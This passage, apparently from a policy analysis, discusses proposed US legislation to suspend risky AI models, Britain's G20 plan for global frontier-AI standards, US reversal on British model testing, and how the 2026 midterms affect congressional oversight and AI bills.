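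The FRONTIER Act, another Obernolte bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill at least states a standard, which Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did not. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* argues for tighter limits on any such power, with a measurable threshold and a requirement that the government defend a shutdown before a judge, so that officials cannot punish a company they dislike. Such limits would also benefit foreign testers, because a shutdown ends their access to the model too.

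### Britain's G20 plan and Trump's refusal

Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. The principles would cover transparency and access to models, so if other governments accepted them, they could give British testers a firmer basis for access than the companies' consent. Burnham also hopes technology companies will sign up, which Mint's *British PM says warnings about AI must be heeded* describes as even harder than persuading governments.

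Trump had told the same assembly hours earlier that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI. The G20 works by consensus, so he could keep any binding text out of its conclusions. A global agreement could in principle bind American and Chinese companies alike, but only if each country could check that the other was complying. OpenAI suggests that the network of institutes could eventually develop methods for this. But China was not a founding member of the Network, and the Senate bill would make it hard to bring China into a coalition on standards.

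The United States can reject worldwide regulation and still let allies test American models, because a British evaluation under a voluntary agreement gives no international body control over an American company. The administration seems to have accepted this when it dropped its objection to British testing in October, less than three weeks after Trump's speech. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) interprets the change as a softer stance on international safety work. Burnham's best chance may therefore be a modest text in which governments agree not to obstruct voluntary testing by their allies.

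### What the midterm elections change

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House.

The most immediate change is in oversight, which does not need Trump's signature. Committee chairs can call hearings, demand documents and issue subpoenas. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that lawmakers will ask how the testing center's mission has changed, what evaluations it now does, and whether leadership and staff changes have affected its independence. They could also ask when ONCD made its request about UK AISI, and what evidence the June directive was based on. Congress will soon be able to demand documents that contain much of what the public does not know about these episodes.

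New laws will be harder to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats must win over at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives if everyone votes. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* points out that the Democrats also disagree among themselves about licensing and liability.

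A bill on the testing center is more likely to pass than most bills, because it has support in both parties and places no requirements on companies. Cantwell, a sponsor of the Senate version, is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. She has also proposed independent audits before release and enforceable safety standards developed by NIST, but Trump would be more likely to veto those measures.

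H.R. 9363 and the other pending bills will lapse if the current Congress ends without passing them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte still hoped the House would vote on a combined package in December. Cooperation between the parties has since become less certain. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, has been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte.
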